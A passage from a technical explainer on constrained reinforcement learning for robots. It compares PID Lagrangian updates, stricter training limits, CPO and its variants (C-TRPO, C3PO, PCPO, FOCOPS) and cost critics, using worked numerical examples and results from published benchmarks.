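PID's worst result was on the goal task, where its final cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Its return there was also more than three times that of the gradient update, largely because the agent drove through more hazards.

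The result is weak evidence about PID in general, because the study used a single, very weak setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With a cost 17.5 over the limit, the integral grows by only 0.00175 per epoch, so λ would need about 570 of the run's 1,750 epochs to rise by 1. The proportional term would add a negligible 0.00175. The PID baseline in Zhang and colleagues used a $K_P$ a thousand times larger. Spoor and colleagues call their choice the most common in practice and say that other settings need testing. A designer who switches to PID with library settings may therefore get a multiplier that responds more slowly than before.

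The study also scored only the last 5% of training, averaging over the final 1.75 million steps. It therefore can't show whether PID shortened or enlarged earlier violations, which is what matters for a robot that learns on hardware.

### The first violation

All of these updates respond to measured cost, so they can't affect the data from the first epoch. If a new policy averages 35 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 25, a first epoch of 20 episodes contains about 200 unsafe steps beyond the budget before λ changes. Faster updates shorten the period of violations after that.

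The same applies when the robot learns a new skill late in training. In the toy model, a skill that doubles λ* from 2 to 4 raised the cost from 25 to a peak of 45. A proportional gain of 0.2 lowers that peak to about 32, but the robot still takes about 2,000 unsafe steps beyond its budget before λ catches up, because the integral term must rise by 2.

A robot that starts under the limit has a better chance of staying there. In speed-limit tasks, an untrained robot is too slow to break the limit, and the cost rises only as it learns to run. On a simulated cheetah, Zhang and colleagues added ADRC to the method of Tessler and colleagues and recorded no episode over the limit in any of three training runs, compared with 18% of episodes without ADRC. The final policy earned 29% less reward. This is encouraging for tasks that become dangerous gradually, but when a legged robot has to learn not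 to fall, its policy is most dangerous at the start of training.

### Training against a stricter limit

A simple alternative to a better controller is to train against a lower limit than the real one. Spoor and colleagues suggest this because individual runs vary so much, but they don't test it directly. They did train the same tasks with two limits, which allows a rough test.

If the real limit is 25, training the gradient runs with a limit of 10 leaves a wide margin for unlucky seeds, since their average final costs were all below 10. The margin did not reduce return on the circle task, but on the other three navigation tasks return fell by 71% (goal), 87% (pushing) and 92% (button).

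In the speed-limit tasks, by contrast, training with a limit of 25 when the real limit is 400 left the hopper's return unchanged and reduced the returns of the walker and the cheetah by less than 10%. The ant's return was higher with the stricter limit, although its results with the looser one varied a lot between seeds. Before choosing a margin, a designer can estimate in simulation how much it would reduce return.

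A stricter limit also reduces harm during training. In the toy model with a proportional gain of 0.2, training against a limit of 10 when the real limit is 25 makes λ rise much further after the first epoch. The cost falls to 25 by the second epoch, which reduces the excess from about 540 unsafe steps to the unavoidable 200.

The margin can also be built into the definition of cost. For their quadruped, Ding and colleagues assign a cost to joint torques above 75 newton metres, although the physical limit is 80, so a small constraint violation does no damage.

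Their experiments also show that a stricter limit can fail when the unsafe event is rare. With momentum, cutting the allowed share of steps with excessive joint deviation from 1% to 0.1% reduced the measured share from 0.84% to 0.07% and lowered reward by about 1%. But cutting the allowed share of steps with excessive torque from 0.005% to 0.001% failed, and the measured share nearly tripled, from 0.0036% to 0.0099%. Even the original torque limit allows only one breach per 20,000 steps, so the multiplier has very little data to react to, and chance could explain much of the increase.

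## Why do trust-region methods break the limits they enforce at each update?

PPO-Lagrangian and its faster variants set λ from cost the robot has already incurred. CPO instead rejects candidate policies with a predicted cost above the limit, but the prediction uses data from the old policy, so it can be wrong about the new one.

### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

An exact formula links the costs of two policies. If π is the old policy and π′ a candidate, then

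$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $A_c$ is the cost advantage under the old policy and $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the robot would spend in each state under the candidate. The robot has never run the candidate, so nobody has data on $d^{\pi'}$. Achiam and colleagues replace it with $d^{\pi}$, the states that the old policy visits. The Cantelli variant of CPO that Tangri and Calliess propose makes the same substitution.

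The substitution is accurate for very small changes to the policy, but it fails when a slightly different policy takes the robot somewhere new. Suppose a wheeled robot has always driven along the left wall of a room, and a candidate policy steers a little more to the right. After a hundred steps, the robot could be among obstacles on the right, which the old data barely cover.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error:

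$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_c(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(s)\Big].$$

$D_{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that the candidate moves from some actions to others in state *s*. ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the candidate's actions. Trust-region methods measure policy changes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. By a standard inequality, if the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For the common setting δ = 0.01, an update can move up to about 7% of the probability, on average across states.

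A cautious algorithm could keep the entire right-hand side within the limit. Achiam and colleagues derive such an update and show that, from a safe start, it never lowers the return and never breaks the limit. With a discount factor close to 1, however, the error term is so large that the steps could be tiny. CPO therefore drops the error term and relies on the trust region to keep the error small:

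$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Both averages use states from the old policy and actions from the candidate. The new policy's true cost can now exceed the limit, but by no more than the dropped term:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

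### What the worst-case bound is worth

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 100. The bound therefore provides no information once ε passes about 0.07.

| Discount factor γ | Allowed excess over the limit | Highest possible discounted cost | ε at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
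| 0.9 | 13ε | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400ε | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 5,600ε | 200 | 0.04 |

Achiam and colleagues used the settings in the last row for their own experiments.

An ε of 0.07 is easy to reach. For example, cutting the corner next to a hazard might have an expected future cost 3 units higher than going around. If the old policy cuts the corner 20% of the time and the new one 25%, the change fits within a KL radius of 0.01. The average cost advantage in that state is then 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the bound allows the robot to exceed its limit by up to 210.

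Shrinking the trust region makes the bound useful again, but it also makes the steps much shorter. Because ε shrinks along with the step, the allowed excess falls roughly in proportion to δ. Reducing the excess from 210 to 1 would require a δ of about 0.00005 and steps about 14 times shorter.

The bound assumes that every change in the robot's route leads to the worst state, so it is far larger than the typical error. A designer therefore can't use it to predict how large the real violations will be. Those violations come mostly from how CPO carries out the update.

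### One update, step by step

Solving the problem above directly for a neural network with thousands of parameters is impractical. For a small step, CPO treats reward and cost as linear functions of the change in parameters, Δ, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad (J_c-d)+b^\top\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta.$$

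Here *g* is the slope of the reward, *b* is the slope of the cost, and the matrix *H* measures how much each parameter change alters the policy's actions.

The problem has thousands of unknowns, but its dual (an equivalent problem in terms of prices) has only two if there is one cost limit. One is the Lagrange multiplier λ on cost, and the other, κ, is a price on the size of the step. The best step is

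$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\kappa}H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

When the cost limit restricts the step, the prices have exact formulas:

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-(J_c-d)^2/s}},\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{r+\kappa\,(J_c-d)}{s}\Big),$$

with $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$. Inverting *H* would take too long for a large network, so CPO approximates the products with $H^{-1}$ by an iterative method, conjugate gradients.

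For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by 1 would add 40 to the reward and 100 to the cost, while raising the second by 1 would add 30 to the reward and nothing to the cost. The matrix *H* is the identity, so with δ = 0.01 a step can be at most 0.141 long. The cost limit is 25.

| Measured cost | λ | Change in the two parameters | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
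|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +0.113, +0.085 | 21.3 | +7.1 |
| 20 | 0.29 | +0.050, +0.132 | 25 | +6.0 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0, +0.141 | 25 | +4.2 |
| 35 | 0.70 | −0.100, +0.100 | 25 | −1.0 |
| 45 | recovery step | −0.141, 0 | 30.9 | −5.7 |

At a cost of 10, the limit has no effect and CPO takes the same step as unconstrained TRPO. At 35, CPO loses a little reward to return to the limit in a single update. CPO computes the multiplier λ anew at each update, so it doesn't need a history of violations to reach the right value. If the robot learns a new skill that doubles the reward slope of the first parameter, λ at a cost of 25 doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 in the same update. The running sum in PPO-Lagrangian would need many epochs of excess cost to make the same change.

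At a cost of 45, no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost down to 25, because the largest possible reduction is 14.1. CPO then ignores reward and takes the longest allowed step in the direction that cuts cost fastest:

$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Achiam and colleagues call this a recovery update. Their worst-case bound applies only to updates that solve the constrained problem, so it doesn't cover recovery updates.

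After either kind of step, CPO runs a backtracking line search. It computes the new policy's action probabilities and rechecks the predicted cost and the KL divergence without the linear and quadratic approximations. If a check fails, it shortens the step and repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a check on the local reward and cost approximations. The search reuses the same batch of data, so it can catch errors from linearization but not errors in the data or the effects of visiting new states.

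By shortening steps, the line search makes training steadier but also slows recovery from a violation. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compares CPO with and without it. Without the line search, the reward varied more between runs, especially when a simulated point robot had to circle, but the policies reached the limit slightly sooner.

### Where the violations come from

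Even if the rest of the update were perfect, CPO would break the limit about half the time because it aims exactly at the limit and its cost measurements contain errors. Suppose the limit is 25 and episode costs have a standard deviation of 50. The average over 30 episodes then has a standard error of about 9, so a policy with a true cost of 25 will have a measured cost below 16 in about one epoch in six. When that happens, CPO allows the predicted cost to rise by 9 or more, which takes the true cost to 34 or above.

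If the reward always favours more danger and the trust region is wide enough for CPO to correct the measured gap from the limit in full, the true cost after each update is the limit minus the latest measurement error. It therefore exceeds the limit in half of all epochs. Averaged over all epochs, the excess is 3.6 unsafe steps per episode, or about 36,000 over 333 epochs of 30 episodes. The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian averages the measurement noise over many epochs, whereas CPO responds in full to a single batch.

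A safety margin reduces this excess. If the designer sets the training limit at 16 when the real limit is 25, the same noise causes violations of the real limit in about 16% of epochs, and the average excess drops from 3.6 to 0.8.

Errors in the estimated cost slope *b* can also cause violations. Achiam and colleagues found that one way of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated the slope for their more complex robots and led to unsafe steps. In the two-parameter example, if CPO estimated a cost slope of 200 when the true slope was 100, its update would make only half the necessary correction to a policy with a cost of 35, leaving the cost at 30.

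The starting policy can cause much larger violations. The guarantee that CPO approximates assumes a safe start, but a robot that has to learn to avoid obstacles or falls usually starts unsafe. With the numbers from the example, a robot that starts at 300 unsafe steps per episode needs 19 recovery updates before a normal update becomes possible. With 30 episodes per epoch, the robot takes about 84,000 unsafe steps beyond its budget during recovery, and it improves at its task only by accident.

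### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in simulation with a point mass, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. In the circle task, the safe zone was much narrower than the circle that earned reward. For the ant, the circle had a radius of 10, while the zone extended only 3 to either side of the centre. The best safe route therefore ran along the zone's edges, where a small error would put the robot outside. In the gather task, the robot collected apples and avoided bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant.

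For a fair comparison, Achiam and colleagues gave their Lagrangian baseline, primal-dual optimization, the same trust-region update as CPO and the better of two learning rates. They ran five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots. CPO kept the constrained cost close to the limit in every task and almost exactly at the limit in the point-mass tasks. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but often corrected too much or too little before then.

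The clearest difference was that the primal-dual method's cost spiked when the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350. Each iteration used 100,000 steps, so the ant had trained for about 35 million steps with the limit approximately met before the spike.

With fixed penalties, the circling ant had ended up either reckless or useless. CPO found a workable price by itself at each update.

One detail makes these results look better than they are for someone who counts unsafe events. Except in the gather task with the point mass, CPO didn't constrain the real cost but a higher one:

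$$C^+=C+\Delta_C,$$

where $\Delta_C$ is the output of the learned failure predictor that Ray and colleagues later left out. It estimates the probability of an unsafe state within the next 20 steps for the ant and the humanoid and the next 5 for the point mass. Suppose the ant enters the forbidden area once and stays for 5 steps. A perfect predictor adds 1 on each of the 20 steps before the entry, so the visit costs at least 25 instead of 5. A limit on $C^+$ therefore leaves a margin on the real cost, and the main learning curves plot $C^+$.

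Achiam and colleagues also compared the real cost of CPO with and without the predictor. The predictor made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors, but CPO came close to the limit even without it. The predictor also spreads a rare, sudden cost over the steps that lead up to it, which makes the slope of the cost easier to estimate.

Large batches probably helped as well. The point mass ran between about 770 and 1,000 short episodes per update in the circle task and more than 3,300 in the gather task. Ray and colleagues ran about 30 long episodes per update for their simpler robots in Safety Gym, where CPO did poorly. If costs vary equally between episodes in both settings, an average over 800 episodes has about a fifth of the measurement error of an average over 30. A physical robot that has to stand up and return to its starting position after every episode is closer to the 30-episode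 case.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) compared CPO with two methods that have no explicit limit, TRPO and TRPO with a cost penalty, on an object-relocation task. CPO caused fewer violations throughout training at all three strengths of the boundary constraint, but it needed more data to learn. After training, every policy succeeded at least 95% of the time. The experiment had no Lagrangian baseline, so it shows only that CPO was safer than TRPO.

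### A trust region that contains only safe policies

CPO's trust region ignores the cost limit until a step would cross it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the shape of the region itself. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), adds a barrier term to the KL divergence. Close to the limit the barrier makes any change in cost use up more of the allowed step, and policies with a predicted cost beyond the limit fall outside the region altogether. For small steps the constraint becomes

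$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta+\frac{\beta}{2m}\,(b^\top\Delta)^2\le\delta,$$

where $m=d-J_c$ is the remaining margin and β sets the strength of the barrier. It follows that one update can change the predicted cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta m/\beta}$. A policy 4 units below the limit can move half as far towards it as one 16 units below. With β close to zero, C-TRPO behaves like CPO. With a very large β, the cost can't rise at all.

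The barrier slows movement away from the limit just as much as movement towards it. A policy that has only just returned to safety has almost no margin, so it can hardly change its cost in either direction. Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO could get stuck at the limit when it started from an unsafe policy. To fix this, they continue the recovery step, which ignores reward, until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. With a limit of 25, normal training resumes at a cost of 20.

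According to its abstract, C-TRPO works by "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training". This holds for an ideal version that knows the true cost of every candidate policy and starts from a safe one. The practical version estimates those costs with the same substitution as CPO, so it also misses costs in states that the old policy didn't visit.

Milosevic and colleagues measured the result on four speed-limit tasks and four navigation tasks, with 10 million steps, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. They summed the excess cost of every policy during training, so lower is better.

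| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,324 | 244 | 11 | 1,768 |
| Cheetah, speed limit | 1,142 | 105 | 228 | 3,340 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 117 | 186 | 0 | 1,299 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 | 5,910 |
| Car, buttons | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 | 22,554 |
| Point, goals | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 | 5,136 |
| Racecar, circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 | 6,322 |
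| Point, pushing | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 | 3,465 |

C-TRPO cut CPO's total excess cost by 74% across the four speed-limit tasks but by only 5% across the four navigation tasks, and most of that 5% came from the circle task. It did slightly worse than CPO on the button task, but the difference was well within the variation between seeds. If each epoch had 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, C-TRPO's score of 6,300 on that task would mean about 126,000 unsafe steps beyond the budget, or an average excess of half the limit per episode. Its final policies also exceeded the limit in three of the four navigation tasks.

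The starting policy probably explains much of this pattern. An untrained ant or cheetah moves too slowly to break a speed limit, so C-TRPO starts inside the safe region, where the barrier works. An untrained car drives into hazards from the first episode, so until its policy becomes safe, C-TRPO relies on the same kind of recovery step as CPO and the barrier has no effect. Errors in the cost estimates also matter. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost critic on the ant task, excess cost rose with the amount of noise.

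The longer recovery accounts for only part of the improvement on the speed-limit tasks. When Milosevic and colleagues added the 80% rule to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO, CPO became safer but still had more excess cost than C-TRPO.

C-TRPO compares less favorably with P3O, which subtracts a fixed multiple of any predicted excess cost from the reward. P3O had far less excess cost than C-TRPO on three of the four speed-limit tasks, with similar or higher returns. Where its excess cost was low on the navigation tasks, this mostly reflected a failure to learn. On the circle task, its return was 0.9, against 30.3 for C-TRPO. On the button task, it had nearly twice the excess cost of C-TRPO.

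CPO had less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, the opposite of the ranking Ray and colleagues found in Safety Gym. This result supports computing the multiplier from scratch at each update, but CPO still went well over the limit during training on most tasks.

### Simpler updates: PCPO, FOCOPS and CRPO

Other methods also limit the step but handle the constraint differently. Projection-based CPO (PCPO) first takes a step that improves reward, then projects the result back into the set of policies with a safe predicted cost. In the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues, it cut excess cost on the cheetah to 81 but got less than half of CPO's reward there, and it had almost twice CPO's excess cost on the circle task. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced FOCOPS, identifies three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic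 approximations, and the inversion of *H*. FOCOPS removes the last two by using only first-order slopes. Sampling error remains, and in the same experiments FOCOPS had more excess cost than CPO on seven of the eight tasks. CRPO uses no multiplier and takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't. Tomilin and colleagues tested FOCOPS and CRPO, but not CPO, on their 24 combinations of task and difficulty. The final policy was safe in 20 cases for FOCOPS and 14 for CRPO, compared with 23 for PPO-Lagrangian.

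### Approaching the limit slowly

C-TRPO's update is slow with large networks, and it needs the separate recovery step because the barrier is undefined outside the safe region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, therefore built a version on PPO, which they call C3PO. The name refers to the central path, the route that an optimizer follows when a barrier keeps it away from the limit and gradually weakens. C3PO subtracts a penalty from PPO's usual objective:

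$$p\,\max\big(0,\;\hat A_c-\min(m,\,wm)\big),$$

where $\hat A_c$ is the predicted change in cost, *m* is again the remaining margin, *p* is the penalty weight and *w* is a fraction between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0.05, the value they used, each update can spend 5% of the margin without a penalty. A policy with a cost of 5 and a limit of 25 can raise its predicted cost by 1 in the next update. If it uses the whole allowance every time, its cost reaches 23 after about 45 updates and then creeps towards 25. When the policy is already over the limit, the margin is negative and the penalty applies until the predicted cost has fallen by the entire excess. With *w* = 1, C3PO is identical to P3O.

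Approaching the limit slowly leaves a margin for errors in the cost measurement, which CPO lacks once it reaches the limit. But this margin disappears as the cost nears 25, and an allowance of 1 unit is small next to a measurement error of 9. An unsafe start is still a problem, because the penalty can only lower the cost from its starting value.

Milosevic and colleagues write that C3PO "exhibits strict feasibility during training", meaning that its policies stay within the limit as it learns. Later they make the weaker claim that it is within the limit for most training iterations. Their main evidence is a few training curves, one set of which they label as hand-picked. Their full table, which uses the same eight tasks and limit as before, covers only the final policies. C3PO finished well under the limit on five tasks and fairly close to it on the pushing task, with a cost of 20.2. It finished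 far over the limit on the button and goal tasks, at 53.4 and 37.9, compared with 33.5 and 28.2 for CPO. It also earned more reward than CPO on both.

The table doesn't include C3PO's excess cost during training, although the same three researchers reported that figure for C-TRPO. Without it, a designer can't tell how many unsafe steps C3PO would take while learning. The two tasks with the worst final costs are also the kind in which a robot starts out unsafe.

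## What happens when the cost estimate is late or unsafe events are rare?

PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CPO's variants all depend on a cost critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from a state or an action. The critic learns from past events, so its estimates lag behind the changing policy. When unsafe events are rare, it also has few examples of them to learn from.

### How a cost critic learns

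For the walking robot, whose cost is 1 on the step in which it falls, a cost critic estimates the probability of a future fall, with distant falls counting for less. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, call such a network a safety critic and train it to satisfy

$$Q_c(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where *I*(*s*) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the policy's action there. The equation makes each estimate agree with the estimate one step later. Training takes recorded steps, computes the right-hand side from the critic's own output for *s*′, and moves the left-hand side towards it.

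The discount factor γ limits how far ahead the critic can predict danger. With γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in 22 steps has a value of 0.098, so an action that leads to it is accepted under a safety threshold of 0.1. With γ = 0.99 the value is 0.80, but training then has to carry information about the fall back over many more steps.

### Why the estimates are late

A critic's estimates reflect the policies that collected its training data. When the walking robot starts to take longer strides, the critic's estimates for the resulting states still come from data on shorter strides or from extrapolation. PPO-Lagrangian normally fits its critics after the policy update, so the update that first lengthens the stride relies on a critic that has not been trained on long strides.

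Old data can also make the critic too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the data include actions taken by a random policy early in training, a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Suppose the robot fell 60% of the time after a certain cautious step under its early policy and falls 2% of the time now. A critic trained on equal amounts of both would estimate a 31% chance of falling.

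Cost estimates are also slow to reflect a fall that happens many steps after the action that caused it. PPO-Lagrangian speeds this up by combining the critic's estimates with the costs in the latest batch, usually through generalized advantage estimation. At common settings (a discount factor of 0.99 and a second decay factor of 0.95), a cost 50 steps after an action has a weight of only 0.047 in that action's estimate. If the critic still outputs zero everywhere, a misstep that certainly leads to a fall with a cost of 1 50 steps later gets an estimated cost of 0.047, when its true discounted cost is 0.61. The estimate improves only as the critic learns to predict the fall from states shortly before it, then from earlier ones.

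Many off-policy methods add a further delay by computing the right-hand side of the equation with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. They use the copy because training against a rapidly changing target is unstable. After each update, the copy moves a small fraction of the way towards the critic. At a mixing rate of 0.005, half the old estimate remains after about 139 updates and a tenth after about 460. The delay averages 200 updates, and it applies again at each step back from the fall. If the critic learned every state separately, the fall would take about 2,000 updates to affect the estimate ten steps earlier. A neural network generalizes between similar states, which shortens the delay.

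At one update per time step, a target-network delay of 2,000 updates lasts two episodes of 1,000 steps. That is short compared with the time a multiplier takes if it needs dozens of epochs to adjust, but a robot that falls 50 steps into each episode would fall 40 times during the delay. PPO and CPO normally don't use target networks, so this delay mainly affects off-policy methods.

### How a late critic misleads the multiplier

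Each of these delays lets the policy move into states whose cost the critic still underestimates. Suppose a wheeled robot discovers a shortcut with a reward advantage of 4 and a true cost advantage of 3, and λ is 2. With an accurate critic, the combined advantage is 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the update makes the robot less likely to take the shortcut. If the critic still estimates the cost advantage at 1, the combined advantage is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, and the update makes the robot more likely to take it, even though λ is high enough to prevent this when the critic is accurate.

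The multiplier λ responds to measured cost, so it rises once the robot uses the shortcut and exceeds its cost limit. But λ has to pass 4 to discourage the shortcut, whereas 1.33 would be enough if the critic were accurate. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.02 and 20 episodes per epoch, raising λ from 2 to 4 takes at least 2,000 unsafe steps beyond the budget if the critic doesn't improve in the meantime. Once the critic improves, λ is three times as high as necessary and, with a cost limit of 25, takes at least six epochs to come down.

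A cost critic that lags behind the policy can make CPO underestimate the slope of the cost, even though CPO has no slowly adjusted multiplier. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, if CPO estimated a slope of 50 instead of the true 100, a step meant to raise the cost from 20 to 25 would raise it to 30.

### What a batch without falls reveals

A robot that falls in 1% of its episodes has a 74% chance of completing a batch of 30 episodes without a fall. The table gives the same calculation for other fall rates, along with the number of consecutive episodes without a fall needed to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is lower.

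| True fall rate | Batches of 30 with no fall | Clean episodes needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

Thirty episodes without a fall are weak evidence of safety. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the fall rate is 9.5%, but the usual two-sided 95% interval extends to 11.6%, so a fall rate of 10% is still possible.

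These empty batches push the multiplier λ in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 0.5% of episodes and the robot falls in 1%. In 74% of epochs the measured cost is zero and λ decreases. A batch with one fall has a measured cost of 3.3%, nearly seven times the limit, so λ jumps. The increases outweigh the decreases on average, so λ rises in the long run, but slowly. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, as in the benchmark runs of Spoor and colleagues, λ would take about 5,700 epochs and 1,700 falls to rise by 1. With a learning rate of 30, a batch with one fall would raise λ by 0.85, but six clean epochs would undo the increase. A robot that still falls twice as often as it should has a 16% chance of six clean epochs in a row.

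The critic has the same difficulty. At a fall rate of 1% and 1,000 steps per episode, about one step in 100,000 has a cost. In 74% of batches no step has a cost, and training on those batches pulls the critic's predictions back towards zero, even if it had started to learn where costs occur. CPO then has a measured cost of zero and an estimated slope close to zero, so it takes nearly the same step as an unconstrained algorithm.

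The critic has to learn from unsafe events to help prevent them. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that a robot learning purely online must fail a few times if its only safety signal is whether it has failed. Training the critic gets harder as the policy becomes safer, because the robot fails less often and its earlier failures come from a gait it no longer uses. The available remedies get more information from each failure or collect failures where they do no harm.

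### Charging for near misses

A dense cost penalizes the events that lead up to a fall. Suppose the robot stumbles in 10% of its episodes and a tenth of those stumbles end in a fall, so the fall rate is 1%. A model that predicts the probability of falling can assign a cost of 0.1 to each stumble. The average cost is still 0.01 per episode, but with 30 episodes per batch, 96% of batches have some cost instead of 26%, and the standard deviation of the cost per episode drops from 0.10 to 0.03. The multiplier and the critic get a usable signal from batches without a fall.

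CPO's learned failure predictor works this way. It still needs falls to learn how dangerous a stumble is. In the example, 100 stumbles with 10 falls would be enough to estimate, to within about 30%, the probability that a stumble leads to a fall. Collecting them takes roughly 1,000 episodes, and the count starts again if a faster gait makes stumbles more dangerous.

A designer who can directly measure a warning sign of failure may be able to train an agent with fewer failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that must reach a goal without getting stuck in traps. The car starts with 25 health points, loses one for each step in a trap and dies at zero. In the main experiments, their method received a signal only when the car died. In a variant, it also received a penalty for every step in a trap, so it got 25 penalties for each death. They describe this variant as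 strictly easier, and their method again had far fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. On a walking robot, body tilt could serve as the warning sign, but the designer would have to guess how much tilt is dangerous.

### Critics that overestimate danger

An ordinary critic is most likely to underestimate cost where it has no data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead train a critic to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, and minimize

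$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_c]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_c]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c-\text{target})^2\big].$$

The last term is the ordinary training error. The bracketed term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. These two effects cancel if the policy behaves as it did when the data were collected. If the policy has changed, the actions it now takes more often get higher estimates. For a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action, the increase is α(π/β − 1), where π is the current probability of the action and β is its share in the data. With α = 0.5, the value used in the paper, an action that has gone from 20% to 25% of choices has 0.125 added to its estimated failure probability. The increase disappears as new data arrive, so it applies during the period when an ordinary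 critic's estimates would be late.

The method uses this critic in the policy update and again when the robot acts. Before each step, it samples actions from the policy and looks for one with an estimated risk below

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V_c),$$

where χ is the allowed failure probability and $\hat V_c$ is the failure rate in the previous epoch. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold after a clean epoch is 0.0003. One failure in 30 episodes makes it negative, and then no action qualifies. In that case the robot takes the least risky of 100 sampled actions.

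Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability of each new policy. They take CPO's worst-case bound, reduce it to account for the critic's overestimation, and add an allowance for sampling error. At their settings, the critic would have to overestimate by about 28 on average for the bound to stay within the limit. This is impossible because the critic estimates a probability, which they cap at 1. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

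The conservative critic was tested in simulation on five tasks: a car, a simpler point robot, a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it, the same arm pushing a block within a boundary, and a four-legged robot that walks without falling. The comparison methods included CPO, an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, and a safety critic that uses an ensemble of networks. The conservative critic cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the ensemble also brought failures close to zero eventually, but the conservative critic did so much earlier.

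The robot's failure rate still dropped below the chosen threshold only after about 500 episodes, and it failed quite a few times even when the threshold was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic being inaccurate early in training. If a robot failed in one in five of those 500 episodes on average, it would fail 100 times before its failure rate fell below the threshold. On the walking task, every method started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that, without extra assumptions, their method fails on tasks that are hard because the robot is unstable, such as learning to walk from scratch.

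Too much caution can also stop learning. If the critic greatly overestimates the risk of every action, no action passes the check, which is why the search ends after 100 samples. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that estimating a constraint from data may restrict exploration more than the constraint itself does. They describe an earlier method, D-ATACOM, that corrects for estimation errors with an adjustable threshold. The threshold lets the robot explore more at the start of training and is meant to bring it to a preset level of safety later. The extra exploration presumably also causes more unsafe events early in training.

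### Learning about danger somewhere else

The critic's early mistakes matter less where a fall does no damage, so Srinivasan and colleagues split training into two phases. Their method, SQRL, first trains a policy and a safety critic on an easier task in a setting that tolerates failures. They suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot or a robot with a person standing by, and also mention records of past accidents. In the second phase, the robot learns a new task while the critic blocks any action whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold and limits the policy's updates.

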